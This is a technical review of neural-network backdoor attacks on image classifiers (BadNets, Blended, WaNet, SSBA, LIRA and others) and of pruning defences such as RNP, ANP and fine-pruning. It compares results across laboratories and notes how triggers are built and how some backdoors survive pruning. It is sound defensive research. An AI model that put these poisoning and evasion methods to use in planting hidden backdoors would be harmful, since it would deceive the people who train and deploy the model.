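The two methods still rank the attacks in much the same way. Of the 66 pairs of attacks, they put 58 in the same order and seven in opposite orders, and in the remaining pair ANP's counts are equal. Three of the seven reversals involve DFST. The other four all pair a local patch (BadNets or Trojan) with either SIG or the input-aware attack. For example, RNP removed more channels for the input-aware attack than for BadNets (59 against 41), while ANP removed fewer (69 against 94). Whether a sample-specific trigger appears to occupy more channels than a patch therefore depends on the method, even when the same laboratory tests the same attacks.

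The agreement on the other pairs is weaker support than it looks. If training happened to mix one backdoor unusually closely with normal classification, both counts for that attack could rise. The researchers also chose a separate stopping point for each attack under both methods, so an attack that held out longer could get a higher count from either method.

### Backdoors that survived pruning

The number of channels a defense removes is an upper limit on the number a backdoor needs only if the removal stopped the attack. ANP removed 199 channels from the feature-collision network, the most in the table, but the attack still succeeded 74.75% of the time. After RNP removed 155, the attack succeeded 1.80% of the time. The researchers suspect that ANP can't find the right channels when the attacker has made the backdoor's features coincide with clean ones. If so, the 199 mostly reflects ANP's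 mistakes and can't be used to estimate the backdoor's size.

Feature collision is the extreme case, but attack success also stayed above 10% for five other attacks under ANP and for three under RNP. Test images that already belong to the target class can't fully explain these figures, because if they had been included, attack success could hardly have fallen to 0.20% in a network that still recognised all ten classes. WaNet and LIRA stayed above 10% under both methods, so a defender who followed either ranking would have to remove more channels to disable the backdoor.

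The attacks also differed in strength before pruning. Adaptive-Blend succeeded 71.86% of the time and SIG 90.86%, compared with 99% or more for most of the others. ANP reduced Adaptive-Blend's success rate to 23.71%, about a third of its original value.

### The same attacks in other laboratories

Two later groups ran RNP on their own backdoored ResNet-18 networks, also trained on CIFAR-10. Iwahana and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, gave the defender 2,500 clean ones, and used a mask threshold of 0.7 for every attack. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, poisoned 5% by default, gave the defender 500 clean images, and used the default settings from RNP's published code. They report the attack success left after pruning, but not channel counts.

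| Attack | Original test | Re-run, threshold 0.7 | Re-run, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.20% | 6.90% | 13.82% |
| Blended | 0.33% | 89.07% | 57.98% |
| Trojan | 2.23% | 99.93% | – |
| Input-aware | 15.24% | 1.27% | 0.42% |
| WaNet | 10.98% | 87.78% | 3.17% |
| LIRA | 13.51% | 90.98% | – |
| Label-consistent | 8.87% | – | 33.60% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 1.09% | – | 1.56% |
| DFST | 4.61% | – | 12.68% |

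Blended had the lowest count in the original test, and it survived RNP in both re-runs. The input-aware attack kept the most attack success after RNP in the original test, but RNP almost eliminated it in both re-runs. A defender therefore can't use an attack's position in the twelve-attack table to predict how easily RNP will remove it from another network.

The stopping rule probably explains much of the results with the fixed threshold. RNP lowered those networks' clean accuracy by less than 0.7 points, so a defender following the two-point rule would have kept pruning and might have removed the backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues also found that, in the layer just before classification, the channels RNP ranked highest on CIFAR-10 overlapped well with those that had the largest trigger-activated change. This is consistent with RNP ranking the channels reasonably well but the threshold stopping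 the pruning too soon.

The same explanation fits Blended in the second re-run, where pruning didn't reduce accuracy, but not BadNets, where RNP lowered clean accuracy by nine points and still left the attack success rate at 13.82%. The re-run used triggers similar to the original ones, a 3×3 patch for BadNets and random noise for Blended. The lower poisoning rate doesn't fully explain the BadNets result either. In the RNP paper's own test with 5% of the images poisoned, the BadNets success rate fell to 0.32% with a loss of 2.3 points of clean accuracy.

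Results for fine-pruning also differed between the two papers. In the RNP paper, it left BadNets at 15.11% and WaNet at 68.92%. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with BadNets at 71.71% and WaNet at 4.60%. The two groups used different versions of fine-pruning and different amounts of clean data, so neither pair of figures can show which trigger is more resistant to fine-pruning.

The result for a single trigger can also change with the image set and network. On CIFAR-10, ANP cut SIG's attack success rate to 1.19% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. In the RNP paper's test on a ResNet-34 trained on twelve classes of larger ImageNet photographs, ANP left SIG's success rate at 25.53%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.18% to 52.52%.

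### Pruning by response to the trigger

RNP and ANP can only estimate which channels matter, because they work without the trigger. Xu and colleagues used the trigger to measure each channel's trigger-activated change in ResNet-18 networks with ten existing attacks. Zheng and colleagues had introduced this measure for a BadNets network. Xu and colleagues then zeroed the weights of every channel whose change exceeded a threshold, and repeated this at a range of thresholds.

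For all ten attacks, there was a threshold at which attack success was low and clean accuracy remained high. In the plots of 512 channels, the backdoored networks had much higher values than the clean ones, and some channels stood out from the rest.

This is better evidence than a successful run of RNP or ANP that separable backdoor channels exist. Removing the channels that respond to the trigger stopped the attacks, which partly answers the objection that such channels may not influence the label.

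The comparison doesn't establish how many channels each attack uses. Xu and colleagues plotted their results against the threshold, a response size, and the same threshold can remove very different numbers of channels from two networks. They also identified a suitable threshold for each attack by looking at the outcome. An attack carried by 30 channels and one carried by 150 could both pass this test.

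Their results weaken the claim that elaborate triggers are always more entangled with normal classification. Averaged over four pruning defences, attack success after pruning was 0.77% for the input-aware attack and 2.59% for WaNet, compared with 33.90% for BadNets and 39.71% for Blended. Xu and colleagues conjecture that a trigger that barely alters the pixels must produce a strong response inside the network to change the label.

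Existing attacks produce prominent channels, but a backdoor does not need them. Xu and colleagues also show that an attacker who controls training can avoid them. Pruning the most responsive channels then lowers clean accuracy as well.

### Poisoning rate

The twelve attacks in the table also differ in poisoning rate, which was 10% for nine of them and 8% for SIG, the label-consistent attack and feature collision.

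The attacks differ more than the gap between 8% and 10% suggests, because SIG and the label-consistent attack poison only images from the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. If 8% refers to the whole training set, the attacker poisoned 4,000 images, or four fifths of the target class. If it refers to the target class alone, the attacker poisoned 400. BadNets at 10% means 5,000 poisoned images from many classes, so the comparison is uneven either way.

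The poisoning rate can change the count even when the trigger stays the same. BackdoorBench (Wu et al.) tested SIG on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18 that normalises a layer's input before the convolution. ANP removed 328 channels when 5% of the data was poisoned and 466 when 10% was poisoned, an increase of 42%. Changing the trigger made a similar difference in the twelve-attack table, where ANP's count is 43% higher for WaNet, which warps the image, than for SIG, which adds a fixed wave.

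Both SIG counts are also far above the 88 channels that ANP removed for SIG in the RNP paper. The change of architecture may contribute, but the published ANP counts for Blended, 42 and 233, show a similar gap even though both came from standard ResNet-18s.

Wu and colleagues think that a higher poisoning rate makes the backdoor stronger and its channels easier for ANP to find, so ANP prunes more of them. If so, the backdoor may not use more channels even when ANP prunes more.

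The RNP paper tested the opposite end of the range by planting BadNets at four poisoning rates and pruning each network using 500 clean images. Before pruning, every network had clean accuracy above 92% and an attack success rate above 99%.

| Images poisoned | ANP: attack success left | ANP: clean accuracy | RNP: attack success left | RNP: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.53% | 91.61% | 0.20% | 92.22% |
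| 2,500 (5%) | 1.63% | 78.83% | 0.32% | 90.26% |
| 500 (1%) | 75.80% | 59.42% | 5.29% | 84.80% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 0% | 14.42% | 0% | 56.32% |

The RNP paper labels the last row 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%. ANP's zero in that row is not a success, because a network with 14.42% accuracy on ten classes is close to guessing. RNP did better throughout, and fine-tuning after it raised clean accuracy in the last row to 77.29%. But a defender who allowed at most a two-point loss in clean accuracy could not have reached any result in the bottom two rows.

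The researchers conjecture that when few images are poisoned, the backdoor channels are harder to tell apart from the useful ones. If so, a defender who protects clean accuracy will stop earlier and report a lower count with the backdoor still in place. This fits the BackdoorBench result, where the lower poisoning rate also had the lower count. Neither result is evidence that lightly poisoned backdoors are small, because neither group used the trigger to measure which channels responded at each rate. Heavier poisoning may still recruit more channels.

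### Training settings

RNP took most attack settings from the original papers and published code, then retuned several attacks to make them work better. Its unlearning step ran for 5 to 15 passes through the clean images, depending on the dataset, the network and the attack. These choices are sensible for testing a defence because they give each attack a fair chance, but they make triggers harder to compare, since each row reflects a trigger together with a particular way of training and pruning.

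An older experiment shows how much training alone can matter. Liu and colleagues had used fine-pruning to disable a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) kept the trigger but retrained the network with different settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimiser, and found a version that fine-pruning could not repair. The defence lowered attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

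Clean faces now activated the backdoor channels too, so fine-pruning left them in place. Veldanda and Garg's result shows that the trigger alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor has its own channels. Because they searched for settings that would break the defence, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a network whose backdoor channels also respond to clean images.

Their tests with several triggers in one network support the same conclusion and required less searching. In one network, lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses all led to the same label, and the sunglasses trigger still worked 94.94% of the time after fine-pruning. In another, each trigger had its own target label, and fine-pruning cut the sunglasses trigger's success rate from 100% to 0%, while the lipstick trigger still worked 52.36% of the time and the eyebrow trigger 82.34%.

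The RNP paper gives one count per attack and doesn't report how much the count varies between training runs, so small gaps, such as 41 channels for BadNets and 48 for Trojan, can't be attributed to the trigger. Training each attack several times from different initial weights, with the same poisoning rate and stopping rule, would show how large a gap must be to exceed the variation between runs.

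## Fixed triggers: local patches and blended images

A BadNets patch replaces a few pixels completely, while a Blended trigger changes every pixel slightly. Although the Blended trigger covers the whole image, both RNP and ANP removed fewer channels for it than for any other attack in the twelve-attack comparison, including BadNets.

### What the network has to detect

The usual BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 is 3×3 pixels, less than 1% of a 32×32 image. The first-layer filters in ResNet-18 are also 3×3, so one filter can match the entire patch. Its feature map then has a high value at the patch and ordinary values elsewhere. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports signs of such a peak. Heat maps of the regions the backdoored network relied on highlighted the trigger, and the largest single activation separated triggered from clean images better than other measures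 of activation size. Averaging would mostly hide the peak, because adding 10 to one value in an 8×8 map raises the mean by only 0.16.

A backdoor may need more than a patch detector. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it responds to the patch in any part of the image. In BackdoorBench, however, Wu and colleagues moved the patch at test time. CIFAR-10 networks trained with the patch in the top left corner still reacted when it was in the top right, but not when it was at the bottom. Later channels must therefore take the patch's position into account. The two top corners may have been interchangeable because training images are commonly flipped left to right, although the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100.

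A blended picture offers much weaker evidence at any one point. In the version Wu and Wang used, each trigger pixel has a random value between 0 and 255, and the attacker mixes the trigger in at 20% opacity. The random values have a standard deviation of about 74, so the trigger adds a variation of only about 15 brightness levels. A detector could multiply each pixel value by the trigger's value at that point and add up the results. Over n values, the trigger's contribution to the sum grows in proportion to n, while the photograph's random contribution grows roughly with √n:

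signal-to-noise ratio ∝ n / √n = √n

A 3×3 colour window has 27 values and the whole image has 3,072, so the trigger is about √(3,072/27) ≈ 11 times clearer over the whole image than in one window. This figure is rough because neighbouring pixels in photographs are not independent.

A convolutional network needs several layers to combine evidence from across an image. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, each output value depends on a window 3 pixels wide after the first layer, 11 after the first group of layers and 25 after the second. The window becomes wider than the image in the third group. A patch could therefore strongly activate dedicated channels from the first layer, while a blended image should produce weak responses in many early channels and a clear response only in later layers.

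*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) found this progression in vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles, represent each tile separately and mix information between them layer by layer. The researchers added a vector to these representations to test whether it would activate the backdoor without the trigger. In the earliest layers, the vector worked best when it covered all the tiles, and the Hello Kitty trigger had a different representation at each position. Changing only the summary token, which the network uses for its final decision, generally had no effect in early layers. Its effect then rose sharply within two or three layers, at a depth that varied between attacks. Convolutional networks mix information differently, so the exact depths don't apply to them.

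Random pixels also offer the network a shortcut. Photographs are mostly smooth, so a filter that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels could detect random noise anywhere in the image without learning the particular pattern. Because a filter scans every position, one channel might be enough. A Hello Kitty picture is mostly flat colour, so it gives such a filter much less to detect. RNP and ANP both recorded their low counts for Blended on a random-pixel trigger, so those counts may be weak evidence about blended pictures in general. Testing a backdoored network with new random patterns would show whether it had learned the particular pattern or responds to any random noise.

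### Why Blended can survive last-layer pruning

Fine-pruning, which removes channels from the last convolutional layer, gives the opposite ranking. Blended needed the fewest removals across the whole network, but it was harder to remove from this layer than BadNets. With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang found that fine-pruning left Blended at 65.39% attack success and BadNets at 5.34%. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* reported 68.22% and 15.11%.

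One possible explanation is that the channels that carry the Blended backdoor lie in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing each channel has a larger effect. In a plain network such as AlexNet, which they used for speech recognition, the trigger's signal has to pass through that layer, wherever it originates. The RNP paper pruned only the last convolution in ResNet-18's final block, which has a skip connection around it. If earlier layers have already put the signal into the block's input, the skip connection carries it past every channel the defender can remove.

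BadNets can also use this shortcut. RNP disabled most of a BadNets backdoor by pruning only the third of the four groups of layers, so the BadNets signal also exists before the final block. The shortcut can explain the difference only if Blended relies on it more than BadNets does. Running the group-by-group test on Blended would help settle this. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) found that the layers most important to a backdoor tended to be deep, which gives little reason to expect early layers to matter most, though which layers were most important depended heavily on the case.

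Another explanation is that Blended's channels stay active on clean images, so fine-pruning would remove them late or never. In the RNP paper, the Blended backdoor survived even when pruning continued until clean accuracy fell below 80%. Two separate tests on larger images also fit this explanation. Li and colleagues, who introduced SSBA, found that Blended's attack success on ImageNet fell below 10% when they had pruned 60% of the neurons, while in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) BadNets failed at 30%. The two papers used separately trained networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

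An experiment in the RNP paper seems to support this second explanation more directly. The researchers first made the network unlearn its clean task and then applied fine-pruning. Blended's attack success fell to 0%, and clean accuracy was 92%. Unlearning weakens the clean features, so it might make a shared backdoor channel easier to find. But it also reduces clean accuracy to about 10%, so the network must then relearn how to classify images. That retraining could have removed the backdoor no matter which channels the researchers pruned.

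Fine-pruning always combines pruning with retraining, and the retraining may explain much of the puzzle. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning alone and after fine-pruning, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Clean images | Fine-tuning, BadNets | Fine-tuning, Blended | Fine-pruning, BadNets | Fine-pruning, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 50 | 82.58% | 100.00% | 30.71% | 99.95% |
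| Wu and Wang | 500 | 11.70% | 47.17% | 5.34% | 65.39% |
| Wu and Wang | 5,000 | 2.60% | 0.86% | 1.83% | 0.38% |
| RNP paper | 500 | – | – | 15.11% | 68.22% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 2.16% | 70.27% | 2.97% | 3.24% |
| Xu and colleagues | 500 (fine-tuning), 2,500 (fine-pruning) | 43.96% | 99.61% | 71.71% | 99.99% |

In Wu and Wang's tests, Blended was also harder to remove when they fine-tuned on 500 images without pruning. With 5,000 images, both methods almost eliminated it. The backdoor's channels don't move to another layer when the defender collects more clean images, so their location alone can't explain these results. Doubling the learning rate cut Blended's success after fine-tuning on 500 images from 47.17% to 10.20%, although the results varied widely between runs.

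The fine-tuning results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that Blended's channels are active on clean images. Training on clean images corrects channels that are active on them but has almost no effect on a channel that outputs zero on all of them. If Blended used active channels and BadNets used silent ones, fine-tuning should, if anything, have weakened Blended more. Instead, it weakened BadNets more in all three laboratories that tested it with 500 images.

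Zheng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that last-layer pruning can work on Blended. Fine-tuning alone left the attack's success rate at 70.27%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 3.24%. They adjusted the pruning ratio for each attack, which may be why they succeeded where others failed. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning alone against Blended (62.17% compared with 1.02%) but better against BadNets (57.42% compared with 99.26%).

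Blended can therefore have a low whole-network count and still survive fine-pruning. A few channels may be enough to carry the backdoor, but a defender who ranks channels by clean activity may miss them, and fine-tuning on a few hundred images may not correct for this. Blended's lower count is also uncertain, since Wu and Wang's counts for the two attacks were nearly equal.

### Larger patches

The RNP paper tested BadNets patches from 3×3 to 10×10 pixels, which is about 11 times the area. If a trigger's size determined how many channels it used, the larger patches should make pruning harder.

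| Patch | Defence | Attack success left | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | ANP | 0.53% | 93.40% | 91.61% |
| 10×10 | ANP | 9.08% | 91.78% | 88.53% |
| 3×3 | RNP | 0.20% | 93.40% | 92.22% |
| 10×10 | RNP | 1.76% | 91.78% | 91.66% |

After either method, the attack succeeded more often with the larger patch, but the increase under RNP may have nothing to do with the backdoor. A 10×10 patch hides almost a tenth of the image, so even a network without a backdoor will misclassify some of the covered images. If it misclassified 16% of them, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 1.8% of the covered images to the target class. RNP also lowered clean accuracy by only 0.12 points with the larger patch, so a defender could have continued pruning.

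Covered images can't plausibly explain the result for ANP, because by the same calculation the network would have to misclassify about 82% of them. A larger patch gives the network more places to detect the trigger, and several channels may learn to do so independently. ANP may also have ranked the channels less well in this network, since the drop in clean accuracy grew from 1.8 to 3.3 points. The test results don't include channel counts, so they can't show whether the backdoor used more channels or ANP ranked them less well.

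Size is at most part of the story. The Blended trigger covers the whole image, and ANP reduced its success to 0.50%.

### A patch designed to excite chosen units

In a BadNets attack, the attacker picks an arbitrary patch and the network learns which channels to use for it. In the Trojan attack, the attacker instead starts with a trained network, chooses some of its neurons, and adjusts the pixels inside a patch-shaped mask until those neurons respond as strongly as possible. The attacker then retrains the network to link their response to the target label.

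RNP and ANP each removed slightly more channels for Trojan than for BadNets, so the pruning counts don't show the unusual concentration one might expect when the attacker chooses which units carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning, however, worked much less well against Trojan than against BadNets. In the RNP paper, it left Trojan's attack success rate at 56.51%, almost four times the figure for BadNets. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zheng and colleagues, it left Trojan at 86.43% and BadNets at 2.97%.

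Triggers that don't cover the whole image can therefore survive fine-pruning too. The chosen neurons come from a network that already classifies clean images, so many of them are probably active on those images, and a defender who prunes the least active channels would leave them in place. But Zheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning alone left Trojan at 99.99%, so resistance to retraining may again partly explain its survival.

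It is also unclear whether the chosen neurons existed in every network tested. The RNP paper treats Trojan as an attack that only poisons the training data. If the attacker designs the patch on one network and the victim trains another from scratch, the patch need not activate the same neurons in the second network. It is then just an elaborate pattern, which could explain why Trojan's channel counts are so close to those for BadNets.

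In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of units more directly. They varied how many neurons the attacker targeted and found that this affected attack success. The result suggests that targeting too few neurons makes a weak backdoor, but it doesn't establish how many channels the backdoor needs in the finished network.

### The sharp loss landscape of BadNets

Another way to look for concentration is to measure how sensitive a backdoor is to small weight changes. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance d in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by about ½λd², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A large λ means the loss landscape is sharp. Wu and colleagues calculated λ on 1,024 images, with and without triggers, for PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

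On triggered images, the landscape was flat for several fixed triggers, including SIG and Trojan, but sharp for BadNets. Wu and colleagues call this their most confusing result and suggest that BadNets may create a strongly activated path through the network.

A simplified final layer shows why such a path could matter. Suppose n equally active channels together contribute a score S to the target label, each through a weight w. Each activation is then S/(nw). If there are only two classes and the other weights stay fixed, the largest eigenvalue is

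λ = p(1 − p) × S² / (nw²)

where p is the probability the network gives to the target label. With everything else equal, one channel that carries the whole score produces ten times the sharpness of ten channels that share it.

The factor p(1 − p) allows another explanation. It is about 0.01 when the network is 99% confident and 0.0001 when it is 99.99% confident, so a less confident network can look a hundred times sharper without using fewer channels. BackdoorBench found that the loss on poisoned training images fell below the loss on clean ones for most attacks, but not for BadNets. Wu and colleagues think this is because random cropping sometimes cuts off the small patch. A common form of cropping adds four pixels to each side and cuts out a 32×32 window at random. A 3×3 patch in the very corner would stay whole in 25 of the 81 possible crops and disappear completely in 32.

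Trojan is also hard to reconcile with the suggested path. The attacker designs the Trojan patch to activate chosen neurons strongly, yet the loss landscape was flat, so strong activation alone evidently doesn't make a backdoor sharp. Comparing BadNets and Trojan networks with the same loss on triggered images would remove the effect of confidence.

Even then, sharpness would not measure how many channels carry the backdoor. The most sensitive direction can combine small weight changes in many channels. A strongly activated path may also have weaker paths alongside it that keep the backdoor working after a defender removes the strong one.

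## Triggers that change with the image: warping and sample-specific patterns

WaNet, the input-aware attack, SSBA and LIRA change the pixels differently in every image. A first-layer filter could match a BadNets patch, but these triggers have no fixed pattern to match, so their backdoors might need more channels. RNP removed more channels for WaNet, LIRA and the input-aware attack than for BadNets (SSBA wasn't in that comparison). But the attacker also trains those three networks in unusual ways, which could change which channels carry the backdoor regardless of what the trigger looks like.

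### How each trigger is made

WaNet's 4×4 grid holds a horizontal and a vertical shift at each point, which makes 32 random numbers in all. Nguyen and Tran rescale the shifts to an average size of s = 0.5 before stretching the grid over the image, and then clip the result so that no point falls outside the border:

M = clip(upsample(s × R / mean|R|))

R holds the random numbers and M is the finished warping field. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its colour from the place in the original that M points to. That place usually lies between pixels, so the software averages the nearest ones.

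The field M is chosen independently of the network and stays fixed. During training, each image has a 10% chance of being warped and given the target label. In the unusual noise mode, which has a 20% chance of being applied, the image is warped with random jitter and keeps its correct label. The trained CIFAR-10 network gave the target label to 99.55% of images warped without jitter and correctly classified 93.55% of the jittered ones.

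The input-aware attack trains its trigger generator g together with the classifier. To stop g from producing the same pattern for every image, Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss for each pair of images x and x′:

diversity loss = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

This loss is large when two different images receive similar patterns. The same training steps update both networks, so the classifier learns to recognise triggers while the generator learns to make triggers that this classifier recognises.

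LIRA also trains a generator with the classifier. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, add noise g(x) to each image and limit every value of that noise to between −ε and ε. They use ε = 0.005, which is little more than one brightness level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The classifier minimises

0.5 × loss(f(x), true label) + 0.5 × loss(f(x + g(x)), target label)

and the generator minimises only the second loss. The two networks take turns for 50 passes through the data. The attacker then freezes the generator and continues training the classifier.

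Each update moves the generator toward tiny noise that the current classifier already responds to. Clean images are shaping the classifier's channels at the same time, so the generator may learn to use channels that serve ordinary classification. The backdoor and ordinary classification would then share channels, but this would have little to do with the trigger varying between images.

SSBA avoids this complication. Before poisoning any data, Li and colleagues train the encoder that hides the string, together with a decoder that learns to recover the string from the altered image. Further losses keep the alteration hard to see. The victim then trains the classifier on the poisoned data in the ordinary way. SSBA is therefore the best of the four attacks for testing the effect of the trigger alone.

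### One shared feature or many patterns

Li and colleagues suspect that a few independent neurons may not be enough for a trigger that varies. If the noise differs from image to image, the network might need separate channels for different kinds of noise.

However, every triggered image gets the same label. The classifier's last layer computes that label's score as a weighted sum of channel outputs, so all the triggers have to raise the same score. One late channel could do this for every image, even if many earlier channels feed into it. The process that generates the triggers may also leave a common mark on the images, which would let the network detect them with few channels even in its early layers.

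The strongest evidence for a common mark comes from a WaNet network that Nguyen and Tran trained without the noise mode, which is meant to prevent such a mark. They examined the network with Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest pattern that sends any image to a given class. The pattern it found was only a few scattered points, which exposed the pixel-level artefacts that the network had learned instead of the warp. With the noise mode, the smallest pattern was about as large as in a clean network, and they infer that the network had learned the warp itself.

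The noise mode may be a weaker check than it seems. The published formula draws the jitter separately for every pixel and direction, as a random number between −1 and 1, so its average size is 0.5, the same as the shifts on the control grid. Because the true warp is smooth and the jittered warp is rough, a network could tell them apart by smoothness without learning the particular field M. If the test images had the same kind of jitter as the training images, the 93.55% can't rule this out. Images bent by a different but equally smooth field would be a better test.

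The input-aware attack needed even more effort to prevent sharing. Nguyen and Tran removed its two safeguards in turn on CIFAR-10:

| Training | What happened |
|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 88.16% of images with another image's trigger kept their correct label |
| No penalty for reusable triggers | About 10% kept it, so a trigger made for one image worked on others |
| No diversity loss | The generator gave every image the same pattern and the classifier failed to learn |
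| Neither | The generator gave every image the same pattern and the network behaved like BadNets |

In the third row, the classifier had to give two different labels to the same input, which is impossible. The second and fourth rows are more relevant to the number of channels. When the attacker lets the two networks learn the easiest solution, they learn a trigger that works across images. With both safeguards, the classifier has to check whether a trigger matches its image, which is harder and could well take more channels. The safeguards would then be the reason for the extra channels, and a sample-specific trigger without them might need no more channels than a patch does.

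SSBA has no such safeguards, and its triggers can carry over to other images. When Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to another, the attack still succeeded 98.1% of the time on a set of celebrity faces, compared with 100% when each image had its own noise. On ImageNet, success fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. They suggest that faces resemble one another enough for the noise to transfer. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* counts this as a defect of SSBA, since its triggers aren't always specific to their images.

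The drop on ImageNet could occur even if the network detects the same feature in every image rather than many separate patterns. The encoder fits its noise to each image to hide it, so moving the noise to another image could spoil that feature. A test on other photographs also supports this reading. Li and colleagues ran their encoder on 1,000 images from Microsoft COCO, and the ImageNet network gave all of them the target label. It did the same for random-pixel images, but that result needs a control, because a network may put all such images in one class even without a trigger.

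The decoder is also evidence of a shared signal. A single network learned to recover the same string from any image, so the encoder must embed the string in some consistent form. Detecting it could still take many early channels.

### Many channels, shared channels and hidden channels

A backdoor can survive pruning for reasons other than using many channels, although papers tend to treat a backdoor that survives as one that uses many. Its channels may also serve normal classification, so that removing them lowers clean accuracy. Or they may be few and separate, but the defender's score ranks them too low.

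*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, traces pruning to the hypothesis that a backdoored network extracts two distinct sets of features, with some components belonging to the main task and others to the backdoor. Channels shared by the main task and the backdoor contradict this hypothesis, but a high channel count alone does not. A backdoor could occupy 300 channels that clean images never use, and a defender could then remove all 300 without reducing accuracy on clean images. Removing a backdoor from only three channels would reduce that accuracy if the network needed them to classify clean images.

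### Last-layer pruning

Fine-pruning mainly tests whether the backdoor's channels have low activation on clean images. Li and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. After they pruned 20% of the layer (about 102 channels), Blended's attack success rate was below 10% on both ImageNet and the face dataset, while SSBA's was still above 95%. On ImageNet with VGG-16, Blended's success rate fell below 10% with 60% pruned, while SSBA's again stayed above 95%.

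Their Blended trigger was a faint version of the 20×20 square they used for BadNets, in the same corner. They therefore compared SSBA with two local patches, and their result isn't evidence about pictures blended over the whole image.

The VGG-16 result is more informative because VGG has no skip connections, so the trigger's signal had to pass through the roughly 205 channels left after pruning, which were the ones most active on clean images. SSBA can evidently work through such channels. The curve doesn't show how many it needs, because a backdoor that used five of them would survive this pruning as well as one that used two hundred.

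In their own test of WaNet, Nguyen and Tran pruned networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces, and at no point was clean accuracy considerably higher than attack success. This shows only that the least active channels don't carry the backdoor alone, but Nguyen and Tran say it proves that a few backdoor neurons don't dominate WaNet. The input-aware attack gave the same result on the three datasets they tried, which supports only the same limited conclusion.

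They also looked for a spectral signature, a direction in the network's features along which triggered and clean images separate. The features of 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 images overlapped completely along the direction of greatest variation. They think a few dominant neurons produce the signature in older attacks, and that WaNet leaves none because it has no such neurons.

A small group of channels could also fail this test. If a share π of the images carries the trigger and the trigger shifts their features by a distance d, the shift adds π(1 − π)d² to the variance in its direction, or about 0.15d² here, where π is 0.19. If clean images vary little in that direction, it becomes the direction of greatest variation only when d is more than about 2.5 times the standard deviation of clean images along their most variable direction. A few channels that respond moderately to the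 trigger would produce a smaller shift than that.

Fine-pruning gave very different results in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), where it reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks to 1.03% for WaNet and 16.13% for the input-aware attack. The retraining that follows pruning probably caused most of this reduction, since fine-tuning alone brought the success of both attacks below 10%. The curves in the attack papers show accuracy as channels are removed, without retraining.

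The same table puts Blended at 90.92% after fine-pruning, while the group's paper on channel Lipschitz pruning reports 3.24%, although the two papers' BadNets results are identical. The higher figure weakens the case that last-layer pruning can remove Blended. It also implies that the warped trigger is easier to remove than the blended one, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found.

### The loss landscape

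In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that the loss landscape on triggered images could be very sharp for the input-aware attack, SSBA and WaNet, as well as for BadNets. WaNet's landscape was also sharp on clean images, with a largest eigenvalue of 176.2.

In the simplified final layer discussed earlier for BadNets, using more channels makes the landscape flatter, but so does higher confidence. We therefore can't infer from this measurement whether the backdoor is more complicated and uses more channels, or whether it uses fewer.

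Another possible explanation is that these triggers are subtle. A network backdoored with WaNet has to give different labels to a clean image and a copy whose parts have moved by a fraction of a pixel. A small change to the weights could push either image across the boundary between them, which would explain why the landscape is sharp for clean images too. With SSBA, the network has to amplify a weak signal, and its output may be sensitive to the weights that amplify it.

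Sharpness on clean images could make WaNet's backdoor channels hard to find, because ANP picks out channels by their sensitivity, and they wouldn't stand out in a network that is sensitive everywhere. The evidence is mixed. ANP reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 0.51% in Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but left it at 86.98% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Pruning by pre-activation distributions

Zheng and colleagues removed that Tiny ImageNet backdoor with a different score. It is based on a channel's pre-activation, the largest value in its map before the network sets negative values to zero. In most channels, this value has nearly the same bell-shaped distribution for clean and triggered images, but in a backdoor channel the triggered images form a second hump.

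They use this in two ways. A defender who has the poisoned training set can measure the entropy of each channel's distribution after scaling it to unit variance. A single bell curve has the highest possible entropy for its variance, so a second hump lowers it. A defender with only clean images can use batch normalisation, which stores the mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ of each channel's output during training. If the training data contained triggers, these differ from the μ and σ that the defender measures on clean images. The size of the mismatch is

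D = ln(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2

Like channel Lipschitz pruning, both methods remove the channels whose score lies more than u standard deviations from the layer's mean.

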